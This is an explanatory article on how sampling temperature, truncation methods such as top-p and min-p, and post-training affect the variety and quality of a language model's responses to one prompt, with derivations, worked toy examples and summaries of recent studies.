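# How sampling temperature affects the spread and quality of a language model's responses to one prompt

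## Sampling, temperature and the score of a response

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes what text is likely to follow it. The prompt can include a question and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The text the model produces is the response. A model given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different responses. Often only the phrasing changes, but sometimes one response is right and the other is wrong. Most of this variation comes from a deliberate random draw, and sampling temperature, written T, is the setting that most directly controls how random the draw is.

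### One token at a time

Models build a response out of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the prompt, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

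Hydari and Iqbal picture the draw that follows as a line from 0 to 1, divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. If four tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the third token's segment runs from 0.3 to 0.6, so a random number of 0.45 selects it. The program appends the selected token to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end of the response or reaches a length limit.

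The program appends each token to the text before computing the next logits, so early draws strongly affect the rest of the response. If the first token of an answer happens to be "Yes", the rest will probably defend that answer.

The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. A prompt therefore fixes a distribution over whole responses, and *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to such distributions. The distribution is too large to write out, so in practice people see only a handful of draws from it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000.

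### What temperature changes

Temperature comes in between the logits and the softmax. The program divides every logit by T and only then computes the probabilities. For a token i with logit $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| T | Logits divided by T | First token | Second token | Third token |
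|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. When two tokens' logits differ by 1, the token with the higher logit is $e^{1/T}$ times as likely as the other, or about 7.4 times at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the tokens' probabilities more even. At T = 1, dividing by the temperature leaves the logits unchanged, so tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities.

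Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so the most likely token stays the most likely, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a mathematical study of temperature. They work with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. Applying a temperature is equivalent to raising every token's probability to the power β, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 means squaring the probabilities. The top two, 0.67 and 0.24, become roughly 0.44 and 0.06 before rescaling, so the top token's share of the total grows.

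The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the chance of finding a system in a state with a given energy (for a language model, the energy is minus the logit). A cold system settles into its lowest-energy state, while a hot one spreads over all its states. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used such a parameter in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities were too extreme or too moderate. They cite a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy as an early use with neural language models.

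As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and programs that accept that value usually switch to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the most probable response, since a slightly less probable token now can lead to much more probable ones later.

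Greedy decoding (T = 0) involves no random draw, but on real servers it often gives different responses to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different responses. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further splits followed. The responses differed because a server processes many requests together, and the number in the batch, which varies with other users' traffic, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different logits, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size,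 all 1,000 responses were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, traces similar differences to the number and version of the processors. It finds the problem worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and so give a small early difference more room to grow.

Two other settings are often used with temperature. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both drop the other tokens and rescale the probabilities of those they keep. Like temperature, they act on the model's output without changing the model, so their effects can be calculated from stored logits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models pick, uses the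 logits from a single run of the model to calculate how likely each number would be under 29 decoding configurations.

Users of the newest commercial models often can't change the sampling settings. In its documentation for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests, because the model ignores them and future models will return an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the same three settings as no longer supported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message that rejects T = 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. These models' responses can still vary from run to run, but the provider controls the sampling. Researchers who want to compare temperatures therefore need models that still let them change the setting, such as open models they run themselves.

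### Scoring a response

Judging whether one response is better than another requires a score for each. This score is called the reward, and there are two main kinds.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. The reward is 1 if a maths answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Few scoring methods are more objective, but this one doesn't measure how clear the explanation is or how readable the code is.

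Most requests have no answer key. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter is any good. For these, researchers train a reward model, usually a language model that they have adapted to output a number instead of text. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, where a human rater has marked the better one. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two rewards determines how likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response:

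$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The formula uses only gaps between responses to the same prompt, so the method doesn't strictly fix how rewards compare across prompts.

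Hasanaliyev and colleagues stress that either kind of reward is assigned to a text, regardless of which model wrote it. The expected reward measures how well a model does on a prompt. It is the mean reward over all the responses the model could produce at a given temperature, weighted by their probability. No one can compute it exactly, because the possible responses can't all be listed. Hasanaliyev and colleagues approximate it by sampling 32 responses per prompt at T = 1 and averaging their rewards.

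Two prompts can have the same expected reward even if one gets a mediocre response every time and the other gets excellent and useless responses equally often. Within-prompt variance measures this spread as the average squared difference between a response's reward and the expected reward for that prompt. When rewards are 0 or 1, the variance depends only on the expected reward. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the within-prompt variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

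### Two sources of variance

Now suppose there are many prompts and the model responds to each of them several times. The rewards differ for two reasons. Some prompts have higher expected rewards than others, and responses to the same prompt differ among themselves. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, says that these two parts add up exactly. Total variance equals between-prompt variance (the variance of expected reward from prompt to prompt) plus the average within-prompt variance:

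$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[r \mid x]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big]$$

Here r is the reward, x is the prompt, and E is an average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies this formula to benchmark scores and calls the first part data variance and the second prediction variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) splits a different quantity in the same way into "between-prompt" and "within-prompt" parts.

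In an invented example, prompt A asks for an explanation of the tides and prompt B asks for a limerick about a tax audit. The model responds four times to each, and a reward model scores the responses on a scale that is comparable across the two prompts. For simplicity, we assume that the four responses to each prompt are the only ones the model could write and that they are equally likely.

| Prompt | Rewards of the four responses | Expected reward | Within-prompt variance |
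|---|---|---|---|
| A (tides) | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B (limerick) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 |

The average within-prompt variance is 3.5. The two expected rewards, 6 and 4, are each 1 away from their mean of 5, so the between-prompt variance is 1. The total variance is 4.5, which matches the variance computed directly from all eight rewards. The between-prompt share of the total is 1/4.5, or about 22%, and the rest is variation among responses to the same prompt. With real samples, this calculation needs a correction because the average of four sampled rewards can differ by chance from the prompt's expected reward.

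The split also depends on temperature. For 0-or-1 rewards, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the fraction of all attempts the model gets right. A change in T that leaves m the same can therefore only move variance from one part to the other. Wang saw something similar when comparing the scores of pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise in the comparisons came from differences between questions at T = 0.2 and from sampling at T = 0.8, but the total was about the same.

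Someone who looks at one response per prompt sees none of this. In the invented case, prompt A is better by 2 points, but B scores higher in 4 of the 16 possible pairings of one response from each. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that in most evaluation work, researchers more or less run the model once on a prompt and treat the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt, so they mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt or the model. Similarly, someone who rewords a prompt, switches to a newer model and gets a response that scores 7 where the old one scored 6 can't tell whether the new wording helped, the new model is better, or the old model might have scored 7 on the old prompt on a second try.

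## What temperature does to one token and to a whole response

Raising the temperature provably increases the variety of a single sampled token. It does not always make whole responses more varied, although people often expect it to. This is because an early token affects how much variety is possible later, and temperature changes how likely each early token is.

### One token

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random draw is. For a token drawn with probabilities $p_i$, it is

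$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. When n tokens are equally likely, H equals ln n, so $e^H$ works as an effective number of choices. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 nats at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2. That is like choosing among about 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Entropy never falls as T rises, whatever the logits are. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof in the style of statistical physics. It uses the inverse temperature β = 1/T and the denominator of the softmax, $Z = \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$. Differentiating ln Z once gives the mean logit, and differentiating it again gives the variance of the logits:

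$$\frac{d \ln Z}{d\beta} = \mathrm{E}[z], \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[z]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The mean and the variance weight each logit by its token's probability at the current temperature, not at T = 1. Since $\ln p_i = \beta z_i - \ln Z$, the entropy can also be written as

$$H = \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{E}[z]$$

Now differentiate both terms with respect to β. The first gives E[z]. The second gives −E[z] − β Var(z), by the product rule. The two means cancel, which leaves

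$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

To get from β back to T, multiply by dβ/dT = −1/T²:

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

A variance can't be negative, so the entropy can't fall as the temperature rises. It stays constant only if all the logits are equal, in which case the tokens are equally likely at every temperature.

Dividing by T³ makes entropy less sensitive to temperature changes when T is high. In the example, the variance of the logits is 0.42 at T = 1 and 0.59 at T = 2, but the second figure is divided by 8. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 therefore adds about 0.04 nats of entropy, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 adds less than 0.01.

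As T approaches 0, the entropy also approaches 0, unless several tokens tie for the highest probability. In that case, the tied tokens share the probability equally, and the entropy approaches the logarithm of their number. As T grows without limit, the entropy approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens.

As T changes, most reasonable measures of uncertainty move in the same direction as entropy. This is because the total probability of the k most likely tokens never increases as T rises, for any k. This ordering is called majorisation, and Mattei and Loureiro trace the result to a 1965 paper by Marshall and Olkin.

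Temperature reaches a given level of randomness with the smallest change to the original probabilities, by a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36 nats. Many sets of probabilities have an entropy of 0.9 nats, but the one closest to the original is roughly 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12, which a temperature of about 2.7 produces.

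### Why a whole response can become more predictable

All of this holds for the next token after one fixed piece of text. A response is a sequence of draws, and its entropy adds up like this:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{first token}) + \sum_a p(a)\,H_a$$

Here p(a) is the probability that the first token is a, and $H_a$ is the entropy of everything that follows a. Raising T increases the first term, but it also changes the weights p(a) in the second. If probability shifts from first tokens that many different endings can follow to first tokens that few can follow, the second term may fall by more than the first rises.

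In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model for a very short story. The model's first token begins a story with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. If it begins a story, 1,000 stories are equally likely. The refusal always has the same wording. For simplicity, the rest of each response counts as a single token.

At T = 1, the first token has an entropy of 0.33 nats and the ending adds 0.9 × ln 1,000, or 6.22, for a total of 6.54. At T = 2, the first token's probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which are in the ratio 3 to 1, so they become 0.75 and 0.25. The first token's entropy rises to 0.56 nats, but the ending now adds only 0.75 × ln 1,000, or 5.18, so the total falls to 5.74. This is equivalent to going from about 690 equally likely responses to about 310.

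A higher temperature can't add variety among the stories, because tokens with equal logits stay equally likely at every temperature. Here it only makes the refusal more common. If the refusal instead had probability 0.9 and the stories shared the remaining 0.1, the same change in T would raise the entropy from 1.02 to 2.29 nats.

The general rule comes from differentiating the sum above, with $z_a$ as the logit of first token a:

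$$\frac{dH(\text{response})}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3} + \sum_a p(a)\frac{dH_a}{dT} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_a, H_a)}{T^2}$$

In a two-token response, the first two terms can't be negative, so any fall in entropy must come from the third. The covariance is positive when the likelier first tokens have more varied endings. In the story example at T = 1, the three terms are 0.43, 0 and −1.37, so the entropy is falling at a rate of 0.93 nats per unit of T.

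Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature means more diversity in language models, and their own counterexample is milder. Their toy model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and writes responses two tokens long. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also close to a coin toss, with probability 0.51 of another 1. After a 0, the second token is almost certainly 0, with probability 0.99. Working out the response entropy at several temperatures gives:

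| T | Response entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.077 |
| 0.6 | 1.052 |
| 1 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 1.194 |

At T = 0.1, the model's slight preference for starting with 1 grows to about 60%, and the second token is uncertain after a 1. Raising the temperature to 0.6 brings the first token back towards an even split, so more responses start with 0, after which the second token is nearly certain. The spread of whole responses therefore falls slightly. This refutes the general rule that raising the temperature always increases that spread, and the counterexample requires only two possible first tokens that leave different amounts of uncertainty about the second.

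It's much less clear how often this happens in real models, and Mattei and Loureiro leave that question open. Real models give every token at least a little probability, so at a high enough temperature all sequences of a given length become about equally likely and their entropy approaches its maximum. Any fall in entropy as T rises must therefore reverse at a higher temperature. The story example never shows this reversal because it gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what readers mean by diversity, since 1,000 stories that differ by one adjective count for as much as 1,000 stories with different plots.

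### Tempering the whole response

The odd behaviour comes from rescaling the probabilities at every token. The alternative is whole-response tempering, also called power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to the power β and rescales only once. Write y for a response, $y_t$ for its t-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the prompt and all the tokens before that one. Ordinary temperature sampling gives the response the probability

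$$p_T(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\beta}{Z_t(y_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^\beta$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Whole-response tempering gives it

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y)^\beta}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')^\beta$$

where y′ runs over every possible response. The numerators are the same, because the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the response. Only the denominators differ. Z is one number shared by all responses, while the product of the $Z_t$ depends on the route a response takes.

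When the temperature is below 1, β is above 1, and $Z_t$ is close to 1 at steps where one token has nearly all the probability and small at steps where many tokens are plausible. Token-by-token sampling divides by $Z_t$ at each step, so compared with whole-response tempering, it shifts probability toward responses that pass through steps with many plausible tokens.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, work through a case with two tokens, a and b, and responses of length two. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a again with probability 0.9. After b, the two tokens are equally likely. At T = 0.5, β is 2, so both methods square the probabilities and then divide:

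| Response | Probability at T = 1 | Squared | Token-by-token divisor | Token-by-token result | Whole-response divisor | Whole-response result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.2916 | 0.4264 | 0.684 | 0.3752 | 0.777 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.4264 | 0.008 | 0.3752 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.2600 | 0.154 | 0.3752 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.2600 | 0.154 | 0.3752 | 0.107 |

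Responses that start with b get a total probability of 0.308 from token-by-token sampling and 0.213 from whole-response tempering. The totals differ because token-by-token sampling adjusts the first step using only the probabilities of a (0.6) and b (0.4). Whole-response tempering depends on the probabilities of the full responses, and b leads to two moderately likely ones while a leads to one that is much likelier.

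*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the ordinary method "myopic" for this reason. In its example, a model chooses among "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, and gives irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature should remove the irrelevant answers and keep the three actions equally likely. But two of the actions begin with "tap", so that token has probability 0.6, while "close" has 0.3. At T = 0.5, the ratio between the two tokens grows from 2 to 4, which makes each "tap" action twice as likely as "close door". As T approaches 0, so does the probability of "close door". Tempering whole responses would keep the three actions equally likely.

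Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that the two methods give different distributions, after describing the belief that they are equivalent as a common misconception. Their proof compares the weight each method gives to a candidate next token a. Write s for a possible continuation after a. Before rescaling, the weights are

$$w_{\text{whole}}(a) = \sum_s p(a, s)^\beta, \qquad w_{\text{token}}(a) = \Big(\sum_s p(a, s)\Big)^\beta$$

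To weight a possible next token, whole-response tempering raises the probability of each continuation that starts with that token to a power, then adds the results. Token-by-token sampling adds the probabilities first, then raises the sum to the same power. In the two-token case, the weight of b is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 with whole-response tempering and 0.4² = 0.16 with token-by-token sampling.

A second result in the same paper shows when the methods disagree about which token to prefer. Suppose one token has probability ε and a single possible continuation, while a rival has a larger probability ε′ spread evenly over N continuations. Lowering the temperature token by token always favours the rival. Whole-response tempering favours the first token as long as

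$$\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\beta}}$$

Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a step that looks likely can lead into many weak continuations.

In the story example at T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.028. The refusal's probability of 0.1 is well above that, so whole-response tempering refuses about 93% of the time, compared with about 1% for token-by-token sampling. In a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) use the same construction to prove that the two distributions can be almost completely separate, even for two-token responses. This requires only that the rival token be likely enough and have enough continuations.

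The entropies in the story example also move in opposite directions:

| T | Token-by-token entropy (nats) | Whole-response entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.89 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6.54 | 6.54 |
| 2 | 5.74 | 6.89 |

Whole-response tempering treats each response as one item in a long list, so the proof for one token applies unchanged, and the entropy over responses can't fall as T rises. But a method that returns a refusal 93% of the time is little use to someone who wants a story, even if the refusal is the most probable single response. Whole-response tempering improves quality only where the model's most probable responses tend to be its better ones. That seems to hold for some maths problems. In one of Karan and Du's tests, on 500 competition problems, approximate whole-response tempering with β = 4 got 74.8% right, against 69.0% for ordinary low-temperature sampling.

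The approximation is needed because Z is a sum over every possible response. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, worked out exactly what a token-by-token method is missing. Take any two candidate tokens, a and b, and compute the odds of a against b under each method. The whole-response odds equal the token-by-token odds multiplied by

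$$e^{(1-\beta)\,(H_\beta(a) - H_\beta(b))}$$

where $H_\beta(a)$ is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after a, a relative of ordinary entropy defined as

$$H_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{1-\beta} \ln \sum_s p(s \mid a)^\beta$$

In the two-token case with β = 2, the Rényi entropy is 0.20 nats after a and 0.69 after b. The factor is therefore about 1.64, which raises the odds of a from 2.25 to 3.69. One run of the model gives the next-token probabilities, but the Rényi entropies depend on every possible continuation, so no rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can compute them.

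Karan and Du avoid this by revising a draft. Their program writes part of a response, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new versions are under the model. This calculation uses only ratios, so Z cancels out. They estimate that the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical maths answer.

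In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) instead generate several candidates in parallel and occasionally replace the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. They draw each candidate's tokens at T = 1/β, which they prove is the most stable choice for a sampler that can't look ahead. Ordinary temperature sampling is therefore a reasonable first approximation to tempering the whole response, and the method corrects it by giving less weight to candidates that passed through uncertain steps.

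### Cutting off the tail

Above T = 1, a more practical problem is that the many tokens that make no sense in context can become likely as a group. Suppose one token fits and 50,000 others don't, and the logit of each misfit is 15 lower. At T = 1, the misfits have a combined probability of 1.5%. At T = 1.5, dividing the logits by the temperature shrinks the gap from 15 to 10, and the combined probability rises to 69%, even though each misfit is still about 22,000 times less likely than the token that fits.

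Even a 1.5% chance of a misfit at each step is a problem in a long response, because the chance of drawing at least one over 100 such steps is 78%. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, attributes the poor quality of text sampled from the model's unmodified distribution to this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

Top-p sampling is meant to remove this tail. In this example, with p = 0.95, it removes the whole tail at T = 1, because the right token alone has 98.5% of the probability. At T = 1.5 it fails, because the right token has only 31%, and to reach 95% top-p has to keep about 46,000 tokens that don't fit.

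Min-p sampling, which Minh and colleagues introduced to keep text coherent at high temperatures, according to *Control the Temperature* (2025), uses a different test. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the condition on the logits is

$$z_{\max} - z_v \le T \ln 20 \approx 3T$$

The right token's lead of 15 therefore keeps out every misfit until T passes 5. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) makes the general point that top-p and min-p both keep more tokens as T rises, but the number grows much faster with top-p. The top-p cutoff depends on total probability, and the tail can quickly make up most of that total, while the min-p cutoff depends only on the top token's probability.

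Min-p's filter still loosens when the temperature is high enough. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compares several methods on the prompt "The capital of France is" at T = 1 and T = 5. The paper's own method, which looks for a sharp drop in the logits, keeps only "Paris" at both temperatures. The other methods let in varying numbers of noise tokens.

The effect of truncation also depends on whether the program truncates before or after applying the temperature. The figures above assume that it applies the temperature first. If it truncates first, it chooses the tokens from the model's original probabilities, so the same ones survive at every T. In the example, top-p would then keep only the right token, however high the temperature. La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, truncates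 first by default. Across the models in the paper's main experiment, switching the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at T = 0.7 and T = 1, where there is less tail to remove. Truncation itself helped mainly where a high temperature had already made a model's text incoherent.

Truncation also distorts the distribution over whole responses, for the same reason that temperature does. After dropping the tail at each step, the program rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens by an amount that depends on the tokens already chosen. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, built versions of top-k and top-p that rescale only once, over all the responses that survive truncation. Although these versions preserve the model's own ratios between responses, they produced worse text than the ordinary versions in most configurations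 with the Pythia family of open models.

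## How much responses to one prompt vary in practice

Models can differ greatly in how much their responses vary, even at the same temperature. In a 2026 experiment at T = 1, one model gave about 14 different answers to the same prompt in 100 tries, while another usually gave one or two. Temperature rescales the gaps between a model's logits, so its effect depends on their original size.

### Measuring how much responses differ

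For very short answers, researchers can simply count the distinct ones among K samples. The count grows with K, because more tries turn up rarer answers. If answer i has probability $p_i$, the expected number of distinct answers is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^K\right]$$

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 14% chance of appearing at least once in 15 samples and a 63% chance in 100, so counts of distinct answers are comparable only when they come from the same number of samples.

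Long responses are almost never identical, so researchers measure how similar pairs of them are. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the number of words that appear in either. Levenshtein similarity depends on how many edits would turn one text into the other. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, used both, along with four other measures, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Text similarity fell as temperature rose from 0 to 1, while average accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change significantly. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's responses diverged quickly, and by about 1.6 they were incoherent.

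Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 but contradict each other. "Everyone convenes Monday" means nearly the same as the first sentence, but their similarity is only 0.14. Many recent studies therefore use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between these lists is a measure of diversity in meaning.

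The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It divides the table of pairwise similarities by the number of responses, K, treats the eigenvalues of the result as probabilities, and computes $e^H$, where H is their entropy. For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 therefore count as 1.22 different responses, and two with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75.

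A third option is to group functionally equivalent responses, using a small model to compare each response with earlier ones. The Distinct Score is the number of groups divided by K, the number of responses.

### One hundred tries at the same word

Psychologists have long asked people for the first word that comes to mind when they see a cue such as "beach". Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, put 490 such cues to three open models, 100 times each, at four temperatures. The table gives the average number of distinct first answers per cue:

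| T | Qwen2.5 (32B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. When 100 people each answered a cue once, they gave 38.4 distinct answers on average. At T = 1, Qwen gave fewer than five distinct answers to each of the 490 cues. It answered "sand" to "beach" all 100 times, while 47% of the people gave that answer.

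Raising the temperature made Mistral's answers more varied but less typical of human answers. At T = 2, Mistral gave slightly more distinct answers across all the cues (9,749) than people did (9,175), but many were answers that people rarely or never give. Its average score for how typical its answers were of human answers fell from 1.62 at T = 0.3 to 0.63 at T = 2, while people's own answers averaged 1.67. Qwen's average changed little, from 2.60 to 2.47. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person who always gives the most common answer.

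They explain Qwen's stability by the top answer's logit, which is far above the others. A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model chooses between one top word and 50 others, all of which trail it by the same amount:

| Top word's lead in logits | T | Combined probability of the other 50 | Expected distinct words in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.0015% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.7% | 3.6 |
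| 5 | 1 | 25% | 21 |
| 5 | 2 | 80% | 41 |

With a lead of 15, doubling T makes the other tokens about 1,760 times as likely, but they were so unlikely to begin with that they still rarely appear. The entropy formula gives the same result, since the variance of the logits is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

### Does post-training make models more peaked?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then put it through post-training to make it a useful assistant. This second phase usually makes a model's responses less varied. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama models using the branching factor. For a response of N tokens with total entropy H, this is

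$$B = e^{H/N}$$

or the effective number of choices per token. It was typically two to five times lower after post-training, and at the start of a response it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Small differences per token add up quickly. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 gives about 6,300 effectively different texts, and 1.2 gives about 6.

Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short opening in the style of a post-trained model, such as "Sure". This alone made the branching factor drop rapidly. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model towards predictable paths already in the base model.

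Post-training has several stages, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each of them in the open Olmo 3 family. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs in which one response is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for its own responses. The team sampled 16 responses per prompt at T = 0.6 on 15 kinds of task and measured the average embedding distance between them. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

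| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity depends more on the training data than on the method. But Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, so the two versions differ in more than their training data. RL-Zero may also have kept its diversity because its training changed the model so little. On a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got 49–61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base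 model and 93% for Think.

Whether responses appear more or less varied can depend on the measure. On creative writing prompts, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar in meaning even as their wording became more varied. Over all tasks, the Vendi score of 16 responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer distinct wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, the drop among correct solutions alone was only 38% as large as the drop among all solutions.

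One likely cause of lost diversity is the preferences of the people who rate responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses a base model already finds likely, even between responses that are equally correct. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore still push towards conventional text. The same paper notes that diversity isn't always lost and that, depending on the model and the dataset, responses can be more varied than the human-written text they are meant to match.

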